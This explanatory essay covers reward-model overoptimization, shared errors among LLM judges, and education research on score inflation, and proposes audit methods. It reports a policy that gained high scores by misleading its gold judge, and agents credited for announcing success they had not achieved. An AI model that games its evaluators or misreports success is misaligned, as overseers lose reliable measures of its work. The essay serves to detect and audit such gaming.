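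In the two-scorer model, this is a negative ρ. The fall in chrF under COMET selection therefore does not prove that quality fell. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that overlap metrics may be biased against such systems and leave open how much of the disagreement reflects real differences in quality.

In human evaluations, selection by one neural metric improved translations in the 2021 study but generally did not in the 2024 study. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that neural metrics mostly improved fluency, which is less useful now that language models already write fluently. In their study, selection by a single metric usually made the translations less accurate. If they are right, a metric that once produced real gains can mostly inflate scores once the underlying system improves.

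### When the second judge has the same weakness

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a policy can score highly with several judges while giving poor answers. Like Gao and colleagues in 2022, they treated one large model as the "gold" judge, in this case gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and they used these scores to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

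Some of the small judges learned only to predict the gold judge's scores. Others also learned to imitate its written reasoning and then went through a round of reinforcement learning. Each small judge then supplied the reward used to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the gold judge scored those policies' answers to new prompts.

Training with the score-only judges produced the familiar pattern. The training judge's score climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's score rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's score kept rising too. Anyone auditing with the gold judge would have concluded that these policies had improved enormously.

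A policy built on Llama 3.1 8B scored well with two different judges, but its gain was largely false. When the researchers read its outputs, they found that it was getting high scores by misleading the gold judge. Revising that judge's instructions to guard against this did not solve the problem. The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, the benchmark from the preference leakage experiments, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. In creative writing, it beat the baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 85.2 percent for the much stronger Gemini 2.5.

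The small judges' accuracy does not explain why the gold judge caught one group of policies and not the other. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the largest score-only judge reached 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9. Liu and colleagues also trained a reasoning judge of the same size by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it the gold judge's reasoning. This judge reached 85.1, but when it was used to train a policy, the gold score again lagged behind the training score.

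A likely explanation is that imitating the gold judge's reasoning gave the small judge the same weaknesses, which raises ρ. A policy that learned to exploit the small judge could then exploit the gold judge too. The other small judges made more mistakes that the gold judge didn't share. If so, training a small judge to copy a gold judge more faithfully can make the gold judge less useful as an audit.

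The experiment doesn't show that every judge would fail in the same way. The gold judge and GPT-4.1 come from different product lines but the same developer, and policies built on two other base models scored lower on Arena-Hard. The gold judge also wasn't independent, because the training judges had learned from it.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

A team choosing a second judge needs to know how large ρ is between available models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied overoptimization.) Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the wrong options. Among 349 models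 on another, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random guessing.

Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even after controlling for developer and architecture. A further test used one model as the judge, grading other models against its answers instead of the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which got no credit for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong.

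*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias when judges read written answers. Nine judges graded 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 percent of a much larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent.

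Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Keeping a judge's own model off a leaderboard is therefore not enough to make the ranking fair. The researchers also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar across developers as accuracy increased. These results are correlations, so to show that similarity causes the higher scores, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

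Newer judges also share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test for reward models. Each judge was 91 to 93 percent accurate, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.56. When the comparison also included three Gemini models, the average was about the same between judges from different developers (0.42) as between the Gemini judges (0.40).

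Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models, with an average correlation of 0.07. But the small models tested were only about 66 percent accurate, where guessing would give 50 percent. If the trained policy's answer is truly better in 60 percent of comparisons, a judge that errs at random 34 percent of the time would prefer it in only 53 percent. Auditing with such a model avoids most of the shared error but also hides much of the real gain, and more comparisons would not change the expected 53 percent.

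These correlations can't simply replace ρ in the formula for a training run, because they were measured on fixed sets of answers and may be higher or lower on a trained policy's answers. Wrong reference labels can also inflate the measured correlation, because accurate judges will all disagree with them. Hossain and colleagues found that added label noise barely changed the result for their open-weight judges, but it could matter more for judges that disagree with the labels on only 8 percent of pairs.

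If the people or models that produced the reference labels share the judges' biases, the error they share can go undetected. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how contaminated those labels are, but every real panel of judges examined in the paper failed a preliminary test of the method's assumptions.

### Pairing judges from different families

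Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared mistakes. They used 15 open-weight models from five families to assess whether claims were true. Besides the models' written verdicts, they used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two models accept false claims. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is

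p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

With one type of probe, pairing across families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, shared acceptance rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The formula shows why the benefit is small. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared acceptance only from 9.8 to 8.2 percent, and a slightly less accurate partner can cancel that reduction.

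The same formula gives a pass-or-fail version of the 1 − ρ result. Suppose two judges each accept 20 percent of the policy's wrong answers before training, with a ρ of 0.36. In the extreme case, the only wrong answers left after training are the kinds that the first judge accepts, so its acceptance rate rises by 80 points to 100 percent. The second judge accepts 49 percent of these answers, so its rate rises by 29 points, or 36 percent of the first judge's increase. The gap between the judges' acceptance rates accounts for the other 64 percent.

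Nearly all the available judges share some biases. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of AI agents that operate computers, using 1,019 recorded attempts that people had labelled as successes or failures. The judges tended to be too lenient. They rejected successful attempts far less often than they accepted failed ones in which the agent announced success. If training taught an agent to announce success more convincingly, replacing one of these judges with another would probably not expose the false gain.

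*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with another kind of scoring model and found that both tended to be wrong in the same places. Researchers don't know exactly why. The paper suggests several possible causes, including overly literal reading, unwritten conventions among the human raters and similar training, but its data could not distinguish between them.

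### What a panel of judges adds

Many teams use several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The reference was the majority answer of 100 people for each of 1,000 examples. If m judges have an average error correlation of r, the panel is worth roughly

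effective votes = m/(1 + (m − 1)·r)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was 72.0 percent accurate, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94 percent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the examples. On a second dataset, the best judge was 84.2 percent accurate and the panel was 77.7 percent accurate.

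A panel can be even less useful for measuring a training gain than this calculation suggests. Suppose each judge's error has a correlation of 0.6 with the reward model's error. When the team averages the judges' scores, the covariance of the average error with the reward model's error is the average of the individual covariances, so it doesn't shrink as the panel grows. In the earlier example, the measured gain would be 2.84 with one such judge or with a hundred. The larger panel would only reduce the random variation in this inflated figure.

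Adding judges whose errors are unrelated to the reward model's would help. If half the panel had a correlation of 0.6 with the reward model and the other half had none, the reported gain would fall to 2.31. This correlation matters most here, and judges that disagree with one another may still share a bias with the reward model.

Panels can also make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by giving each of five open-weight models two prompts, then compared two statistical tests on samples of 100 answer pairs. One test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, while the other counted each answer pair once. On one set of prompts, the first test found a significant difference and the second did not in 28 percent of the samples. Counting each pair once avoids this false confidence, but it doesn't remove a bias that the judges share.

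The results are better for questions with definite answers, especially when judges must produce the answers themselves. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families never agreed on a wrong answer across 530 mathematics problems. They agreed on a wrong answer for 6 of 198 difficult science questions, and the paper counts four of those cases as genuine shared errors. In one, all four models made the same assumption about an accelerating object and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

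Other tests with definite answers were less favorable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found that on open-ended questions, correlations between pairs of models can greatly understate how often all the models fail together.

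Weighting the judges differently might recover some of the lost information. Kohli found that established methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Gupta and Joshi report that another method, which accounts for shared influences on the judges, outperformed majority voting on most benchmarks. They note that nobody had tested either approach inside reinforcement learning.

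A panel of judges may be more useful for choosing outputs than for auditing the result. In the selection model, suppose nine judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of 0.39. If the team uses their average score as the reward, best-of-100 selection raises quality by 2.08, with inflation of 0.95. With a single judge, the quality gain and the inflation are both 1.77. Kovacs and colleagues saw a similar benefit in translation, where human raters significantly preferred the output chosen by the best combination of metrics to the model's ordinary output. But a team that uses all its judges to choose outputs has none left to audit the gain independently.

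## What did education research learn about inflated test scores?

Education researchers have studied inflated gains since about 1990, when many American states and districts were already holding schools accountable for their test results. *Score inflation* is their term for a rise in scores that is larger than the rise in what students know. They usually audit gains with a second test that teachers have little reason to prepare students for.

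### A test is a sample

No test can cover everything a third grader should know about mathematics. Test writers choose a few dozen questions from the whole subject, or *domain*, and the score is useful only as an estimate of how well a student has mastered that domain. A pollster can similarly predict an election by surveying 1,000 voters, but not if a candidate finds out who those voters are and campaigns only to them.

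Suppose mathematics consists of ten equally important topics, a test covers four of them, and students have mastered 50 percent of each topic. Their test score and their average mastery are both 50 percent. The school then moves lesson time from the untested topics to the tested ones. Mastery of the four tested topics rises to 80 percent, and mastery of the other six falls to 40 percent. The score rises by 30 points, but average mastery rises by only 6, to 56 percent, so 24 of the 30 points are inflation. If mastery of the untested topics had fallen to 30 percent, the score would still be 80, although students would know no more mathematics overall than before.

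The students in this example learned the four tested topics, and nobody cheated. The score became misleading because those topics no longer represented the other six.

Koretz and Béguin (2010) explain in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* why the same test can work well when the stakes are low. Students who are good at one part of a subject are usually good at the rest, so a score on a few topics predicts performance on the others. High stakes weaken that connection because teachers can raise performance on the tested part alone. A validation study done before the stakes rose would have measured a relationship that the higher stakes then changed.

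### A district that changed tests

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third graders in a large, high-poverty city district that took part anonymously. Through 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers call Test C, and then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 students in 36 schools, whose teachers had been working with Test B for four years.

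The results are in grade equivalents, which count school years and months. A score of 3.7 was average for a third grader at the time of year the district gave its tests.

| Year | Mathematics test | Median school's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, the district's test at the time | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

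Mathematics scores on Test B rose by six months between 1987 and 1990, but on Test C, the 1990 students were about four months behind those of 1986. The gap between the two tests in 1990 was even larger than the table shows, because Test C's national averages were out of date. With newer averages, the Test C score falls to 3.7, six months below Test B.

The Test C score from 1986 was probably inflated too, since teachers knew that test well by then. In both 1986–87 and 1990, the familiar test gave the higher result. Test B's newer and harder national averages explain some of the 1987 drop, but probably only a month or two of it.

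About 750 students took both tests in 1990. In mathematics, the median student was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C. The gap was 13 percentile points in vocabulary but only 4 in reading.

The researchers gave other groups of students two more tests. One was a parallel form of Test B, with new questions built to the same plan. Students scored almost the same on it as on the district's own test, and the medians differed by at most two percentile points. They should have scored lower on the parallel form if they had tried less hard on an unofficial test, or if their teachers had drilled them on the official test's exact questions. Extra practice could have hidden a small drop, and only about 135 students took each part, but low effort and drilling on exact questions are still unlikely to explain the 16-point gap in mathematics.

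The other test covered the same content as Test B in a different format, with open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions that had more than one right answer. Because this format was harder, the researchers first matched its scores to Test B's in two other districts, where Test B was not high-stakes. Even after this adjustment, students scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading than they had on Test B.

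These preliminary results came from one grade in one district and were less consistent in reading, where the median school did about as well on Test C as on Test B in 1990. Changes in the student population can't explain the overall decline on Test C, because the schools' average minority enrollment hardly changed.

### Kentucky and Texas

Later studies compared whole states' results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples students across the country and carries no penalties for schools with low scores. Kentucky's accountability test (KIRIS) showed large gains in the 1990s. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, by Koretz and Barron (1998), used NAEP to examine how much of the improvement was real. Koretz and Béguin cite it as one of the studies that found very large inflation. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information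 System (KIRIS)*, by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), reported a survey in which Kentucky teachers credited their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

In Texas, students had to pass the state test, TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the results affected evaluations of teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle." *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton et al., 2000) compared these gains, in standard deviations, with gains on the national NAEP test. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth graders gained 0.31 in reading on TAAS but 0.13 on NAEP. Students of color gained as much as 0.49 on TAAS but 0.15 on NAEP. If the two tests measured the same skills, less than half of the TAAS gain reflected real improvement.

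Some of the improvement in Texas was real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national increase, although the TAAS gains were larger still. In eighth-grade mathematics, Texas improved only slightly more than the country on NAEP, while TAAS scores rose sharply.

The tests also showed different trends in the gap between black and white students. The gap shrank substantially on TAAS but widened slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about half as large on TAAS as on NAEP. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority students may have spent more time on test preparation. TAAS was also too easy for some students, and gaps look smaller when strong students reach the maximum score.

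A smaller part of the study found a different kind of disagreement. About 2,000 fifth graders in 20 schools took TAAS and then took three other tests a few weeks later.

| Pair of measures | Correlation across students | Correlation across school averages |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the other tests (mathematics and science) | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS mathematics and another mathematics test | 0.46 | 0.02 |

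Students who did well on TAAS mathematics tended to do well on the other mathematics test, but schools' average TAAS scores had almost no relationship with their averages on the other test. Schools with more students in the subsidized lunch program, a measure of poverty, scored lower on the other mathematics test, as is usual (correlation −0.72), but not on TAAS mathematics (0.13). Differences in how schools prepared students for TAAS could produce this pattern, but the 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues did not establish the cause.

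### Which kinds of preparation inflate a score?

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, proposed a way to distinguish real gains from inflated ones. Their framework, as Koretz and Béguin describe it, treats a test as a collection of *performance elements*, which are any aspects of performance that affect the score or matter to the conclusion people draw from it. Examples include knowing how to find the slope of a line and being used to multiple-choice questions.

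Each element has two weights. Its *test weight*, λ, is how much the score S changes when performance on the element, π, changes slightly:

λ = ∂S/∂π

Its *inference weight*, w, is how important the element is to the target, meaning what people want to learn from the score. Koretz and Béguin caution that people usually leave inference weights vague. But if we knew them, and if the score and the target were both weighted sums of the elements, then

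inflation = sum over all elements of (λ − w) × change in π

In the example with ten topics, each topic has an inference weight of 1/10. The test weight is 1/4 for each tested topic and zero for each untested one. The four tested topics contribute 4 × 0.15 × 30 = 18 points of inflation. The six untested topics contribute another 6 × (−0.1) × (−10) = 6 points, for a total of 24.

Mismatches between the two sets of weights correspond to the deficiency, contamination and distortion that Brogden and Taylor described in hiring criteria. A test can have all these faults for years without inflating score gains. If both sets of weights add up to one and performance improves equally on every element, the formula gives zero inflation. Gains become inflated when preparation improves performance more on the overweighted elements than on the others.

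The framework classifies preparation by its likely effect on gains. The last column of the table adds the closest equivalent when training a policy.

| Kind of preparation | Example in a school | Effect on the gain | Equivalent for a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effective teaching | Students understand fractions better in any setting | Real | The policy reasons better on all kinds of questions |
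| Reallocation | Lessons move from untested topics to tested ones | Real or inflated | Answers include more of the facts a rubric lists but become less concise |
| Coaching | Students learn tricks that work only on this test | Mostly inflated | The policy learns wording that the judge overrates |
| Cheating | A teacher gives out the questions beforehand | Inflated | Test questions appear in the training data |

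Reallocation produces a real gain when the topics that lose time matter little to the target. For example, a school improves its teaching when it replaces lessons on an obsolete topic with lessons on fractions. If the neglected topics are important, the score rises more than performance on the target does, though it may still measure the tested topics accurately.

Coaching makes scores misleading even on the topics a test covers. Koretz and Béguin quote a Massachusetts test-preparation book that advises students to memorize the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because question writers usually give Pythagorean theorem problems whole-number answers. A student who follows this advice may answer the questions correctly without understanding the theorem. But some practice with a test's format can make the score more accurate if the unfamiliar format was keeping a student from showing what they knew.

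Test writers create such opportunities whenever they repeat a choice that doesn't matter. For example, if every graph on a test shows a line with a positive slope, teachers can prepare students for only positive slopes. Writing new questions doesn't remove the pattern. Texas published its TAAS questions after each test and wrote new ones every year, but Klein and colleagues observe that each version looked much like the last.

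Scoring rules can have the same effect. Koretz and Béguin cite a 1995 study by Stecher and Mitchell, who described "teaching to the rubric." One teacher told them, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." The medical policy described earlier likewise improved on what its rubric rewarded and got worse at what the rubric neglected.

### What a gap between two tests can mean

A state test and NAEP can show different gains even without inflation. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, concede that real improvement may not carry over fully from one test to another, because the tests have different purposes. If a state teaches and tests more statistics, its students may improve more on the state test than on NAEP. Koretz and Hamilton conclude that comparing trends on two tests is useful only when the gap is very large.

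Student motivation is another possible explanation, since NAEP scores don't affect whether students pass a grade. Klein and colleagues answer that if students make the same reduced effort every year, their scores will be lower but the measured gain will be accurate, just as a judge's constant error cancels out of a before-and-after comparison. A change over time in effort, or in which students take each test, would still distort the gain. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas was excluding more students with disabilities.

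The way states report results can also create a gap. Many report the percentage of students above a cut score, such as the one for "proficient." Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, simulated two years of scores in which the average rose and the spread narrowed. With a cut score of 500, the share who passed rose from 63 to 84 percent. With a cut score of 700 it stayed at 26 percent, and with 800 it fell from 5 to 2 percent. Two tests with different cut scores could therefore report opposite trends for the same students.

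Averages avoid that problem, but they depend on the units of the scale. If a test's publisher stretched the top of the scale, a gain among strong students would look larger. Thiessen and colleagues instead estimated P, the probability that a randomly chosen score from the later year is higher than a randomly chosen score from the earlier year. P depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching the scale doesn't change it. They then converted it to

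V = √2 · Φ⁻¹(P)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. V can be read roughly as a gain in standard deviations. In the simulation P was 0.61, which gives a V of 0.40.

They applied this method to 215 trends from 32 states. Between 2003 and 2005, the average gain was 0.118 on state tests and 0.034 on NAEP. Over the next two years, the average gains were 0.102 and 0.062. The choice of scale therefore doesn't explain the whole gap. According to Thiessen and colleagues, other studies had also concluded that differences in content, motivation, student populations, question formats or time limits could not explain the gaps they examined.

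In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared 628 pairs of two-year changes in state test and NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024. On average, state test scores rose by 0.046 standard deviations every two years, while NAEP scores fell by 0.005. The researchers say this pattern is consistent with both score inflation and a legitimate focus on what states chose to teach, and they don't attribute it to either.

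They also found that state tests had some value as a guide to progress. After allowing for measurement error, they estimated a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between changes on state tests and changes on NAEP, so states that improved more on one usually improved more on the other. But NAEP tests only a sample of students in each state, and the typical error in a state's two-year change is about 0.05, as large as the average gap. A gap of that size in one state over two years could easily be due to chance.

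### Was it cheating?

In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Richard Phelps accepts that scores were inflated but disputes the cause. He re-examines the reports of John Cannell, a West Virginia physician, which first drew attention to the problem. In 1987 Cannell found that every state was scoring above the national average on commercial elementary school tests, a result that became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. School districts bought these tests and ran them without outside supervision. Staff could look at the questions in advance, allow extra time and reuse the same questions for years. Nearly all of the tests had no formal consequences for students, teachers or schools, so Phelps blames cheating and lax security rather than high stakes.

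As evidence, Phelps used Cannell's data to build a rough measure of score inflation, adjusted for each state's NAEP results. It averaged 10.6 points in 12 states with lax test security and 8.9 points in six states with tight security. But it averaged 11.4 points in states with a high-stakes test and 8.2 points in states without one. That difference is larger and is in the direction Phelps's opponents predict, but it isn't statistically significant, and the data are too crude to settle the question.

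The parallel form in the 1991 study is stronger evidence on this point. If teachers had leaked the questions, allowed extra time or changed answers on the official test, scores should have dropped when the researchers gave students new questions, but they barely changed. Cheating may still explain much of what Cannell found in other districts, but it doesn't seem to explain the inflation in this one.

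Phelps also argues that coaching has too little effect to cause serious inflation. He cites a 1990 review by Becker, which found that coaching for the SAT, a college admission test, raised scores by 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal section and 0.16 on the mathematics section. These gains are modest for a student paying for a course, but they are larger than the average two-year gap between state tests and NAEP. The mathematics gain is also close to the four-year gap of 0.18 in reading for white fourth graders in Texas. Schools can also spend far longer on preparation than a commercial course does. Coaching this effective could therefore explain an ordinary gap, but probably not the largest ones on its own. Reallocation, which SAT coaching studies don't measure, could add to its effect.

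There is little evidence on what teachers did or how much each practice inflated scores. Nonpartisan Education Review's *Dismissive Reviews in Education Policy Research* collects Koretz's public statements alongside Phelps's rebuttals. In one interview, Koretz said there were few studies of score inflation but their results were consistent. In another, he said the effects of test preparation were extremely hard to quantify and research on them had a big gap. Phelps replies that experiments on coaching go back decades. They disagree partly about which research counts, since most of the coaching experiments did not examine what happens when a whole school system teaches toward one test.

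### What carries over to reward models

A score that was valid before optimization can still show gains that aren't real afterward. In the Texas schools, students' TAAS mathematics scores still correlated moderately with their scores on another mathematics test, but the schools' average scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated. Similarly, a judge might usually recognize the better of two answers from the same policy, yet rank a worse policy above a better one because training taught the worse one to write in a style the judge overrates. Developers who validate a judge on individual answers should therefore also check whether it ranks trained policies correctly.

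An audit should measure the same target quality as the optimized score without sharing its predictable features. The mathematics results from 1991 show what each choice of audit would have revealed:

| Audit of Test B | What changed | Drop in mathematics percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel form | Only the questions | 0 |
| Test C | The whole test, though still multiple choice | 16 |
| Alternate test | The format, with the content kept similar | 15 |

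For the household-finance team, using the training judge to grade answers to new questions is like using the parallel form. Having financial advisers grade the answers without the rubric is more like using the alternate test, provided the advisers judge the same target quality. If they rated how pleasant the answers were to read, their ratings might not rise even if the answers had become more useful.

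The problem of scale also applies here. If the judge's average grade rises by 1.8 points out of 10 and the advisers' average rises by 0.4 points out of 5, subtracting one gain from the other is meaningless. The team could instead calculate P for each, using the scores before and after training. This would make the two gains comparable, although the team would still need to account for tied grades and random noise in the advisers' ratings.

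An audit also becomes less useful once people prepare for it. Thiessen and colleagues cite a 1998 warning that states would find ways to raise their NAEP scores if pressured to do so. The translation metric BLEURT similarly became less useful once researchers began using it as a reward.

### Where policies differ from students

A policy is easier to audit than a group of students. Students have to sit two separate tests, and both their effort and the group that turns up can differ between them. A team can avoid both problems by having the training judge and the audit measure score the same answers. It can also save a copy of the policy from before training and test it again years later. The 1991 researchers had no way to give Test B to the third graders of 1986, although they could give the old test to the third graders of 1990.

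Teams can also repeat the training. Researchers have added a known bias to the reward, retrained the policy from the same starting point and measured the difference. This lets them identify the cause of an inflated gain with much more confidence than education researchers usually can. Education researchers have to infer the causes of score inflation from trends, because they could not send the same Texas children through school again without TAAS.

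But training optimizes a score far harder than a school does. A school may see its results once a year, while a policy in reinforcement learning can receive a reward for each of many thousands of answers. Teachers mostly exploit patterns that someone has noticed, such as whole-number triangles. A policy can also find flaws nobody knew about, as the speech network did when it learned to put a loud click at the start of each recording. Teachers also care about things besides the score, and the school day limits how much time they can move between topics.

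The amount of score inflation in schools is a poor guide to how much a trained policy will show. The average gap of 0.05 standard deviations built up over two years of ordinary teaching, whereas a single training run can make outputs worse than they were at the start. Tricks can also spread more easily among models. A coached student uses a shortcut on one exam, but every copy of a policy has the same learned habits, and a model trained on its outputs may pick them up too.

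## How can inflation be detected?

Grades from human experts are the natural audit measure, but they cost too much to collect at every checkpoint of every training run. Researchers have therefore devised cheaper comparisons. Each detects some kinds of error and misses others, so a result that shows no inflation is usually harder to interpret than one that does.

### Audit items inside the test

The education studies mostly relied on a separate test such as NAEP. Koretz and Béguin explain that this is often impractical because NAEP covers only three grades, is not given every year, and uses a different scale from the state tests. They proposed *self-monitoring assessments*, which put the audit inside the high-stakes test. Most questions follow the usual patterns, but a few *audit items* cover the same subject in ways that students are unlikely to have practiced in test preparation.

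A content audit item covers important material that the test normally omits, while a style audit item covers familiar material in an unfamiliar form. For example, if the usual questions on the Pythagorean theorem have whole-number answers, a style audit item might allow a calculator and have an answer of 7.3, so memorizing the 3:4:5 ratio would not help.

If students improve on the ordinary items but not on the audit items, preparation has probably inflated the scores. Equal improvement on both suggests the gain is real, but only if the audit items avoid the patterns that teachers exploit.

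It also matters when the audit items are introduced. Because most questions change each year, test publishers repeat a few *linking items* to tell whether a higher score means better students or an easier test. Coaching can make the linking items easier too. The publisher then mistakes the effect of coaching for learning and builds the inflation into the scale, which leaves no clean scale for audit items that arrive later. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs that deal with this problem in different ways:

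| Design | When the audit items enter | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, static (IIS) | In the first year, with the same items every year | All items share a scale set before any coaching | Designers must guess what teachers will coach, and teachers may get to know the audit items |
| Initial, dynamic (IID) | In the first year, as several sets that then take turns | Harder to prepare for, with broader coverage | Needs more items, and designers must still guess |
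| Added later (PIN) | After two or more years | Can target the patterns that teachers actually exploit | Can't measure the inflation that came before |
| Combined (IPIN) | One set at the start and another later | The first set links the second to the original scale | Takes up more of the test, and the first set must stay uninflated |
| Added later, with outside students (PIEC) | At any time, with students elsewhere taking both kinds of item | Restores a common scale | Expensive, and the outside students may try less or follow a different curriculum |

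Koretz and Béguin consider it impractical to make the whole test unpredictable, because that would require too many new questions and make it hard to compare one year with the next. They also foresee a political obstacle to audit items, which can leave reported gains unchanged or make them look smaller, so people who want large gains have little reason to adopt them.

### The New York pilots

The first trials used New York State's mathematics tests for grades 4, 7 and 8, where inflation was already well documented. In the testing program's first three years, the average eighth-grade score rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP score rose over a four-year period that included those years. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) therefore examined only whether audit items could detect inflation, not how much there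 was.

The researchers ran three studies. In the first, they put six audit items into each form of a field test given to small samples of students. In the second, they put up to four into each form of the real test. In the third, the audit items were questions on previously untested standards, which the state had added when it lengthened its tests.

Let N be the share of ordinary items a student gets right and A the share of audit items. The researchers' model amounts to

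N − A = I + D + noise

where I is the student's inflation and D is the difference there would be without any inflation. For example, D is positive if the audit items are simply harder. Measuring D would have required results from the first year of the program, before teachers had learned its patterns, and nobody had given the audit items then.

The researchers instead compared groups of students. Schools often concentrate on "bubble students", who are expected to score just below the cut for "proficient", because a small improvement by these students helps the school's results most. If D is the same for everyone and bubble students receive more test preparation, N − A should be larger for them. The researchers defined bubble students as those who had missed the cut by up to three points the year before.

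In grade 4, seven of the eight test forms gave usable results. N − A was larger for bubble students on all seven, and on six of them a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Results for low-income students were weaker and less consistent. In the third study, which had the most statistical power, the effect for low-income students was about a third as large as the effect for bubble students.

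The pilots also produced several null results. On most seventh-grade forms, the audit items were barely harder than the ordinary ones, so they probably didn't work as audits. The researchers had made many audit items very similar to ordinary ones so that little besides the predictable feature would differ, and they acknowledge that this risked too little novelty. In one grade, the state's own test seemed to have become less predictable, which left little for the audit items to detect. In the first two studies, each student also answered so few audit items that N − A was very noisy. A missing gap could therefore mean no inflation, audit items that were too familiar, or too few audit items.

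The journal that published the original proposal also published comments on it, including Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010), *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments*. Briggs (2010) recommends an alternative in the title of another comment, *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*. An experiment would avoid the assumption that D is the same for bubble students as for everyone else.

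### Held-out rubric items

A team could adapt self-monitoring assessments to reward models by keeping some rubric items out of the reward, though this is a proposal, not an established method. Suppose the household-finance team's rubric has 20 items, and its advisers write five more that never affect training. Before training, the policy meets half the items in each set on average. Afterward, it meets 80 percent of the items used in training and 55 percent of the held-out ones.

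The team can measure D by scoring the untrained policy's answers on both sets, and D then cancels out. The trained items improved by 30 points and the held-out items by 5, a difference of 25 points.

The gap between the gains on trained and held-out items can overstate the inflation, because the policy may really have improved on the items it trained on. Suppose the gains are 30 and 5 points, the judge's verdicts are correct, and the held-out items account for a fifth of what matters in an answer. The overall gain is then 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 points, so the gain on the trained items overstates it by only 5 points. The inflation is larger if the judge also gives undeserved credit.

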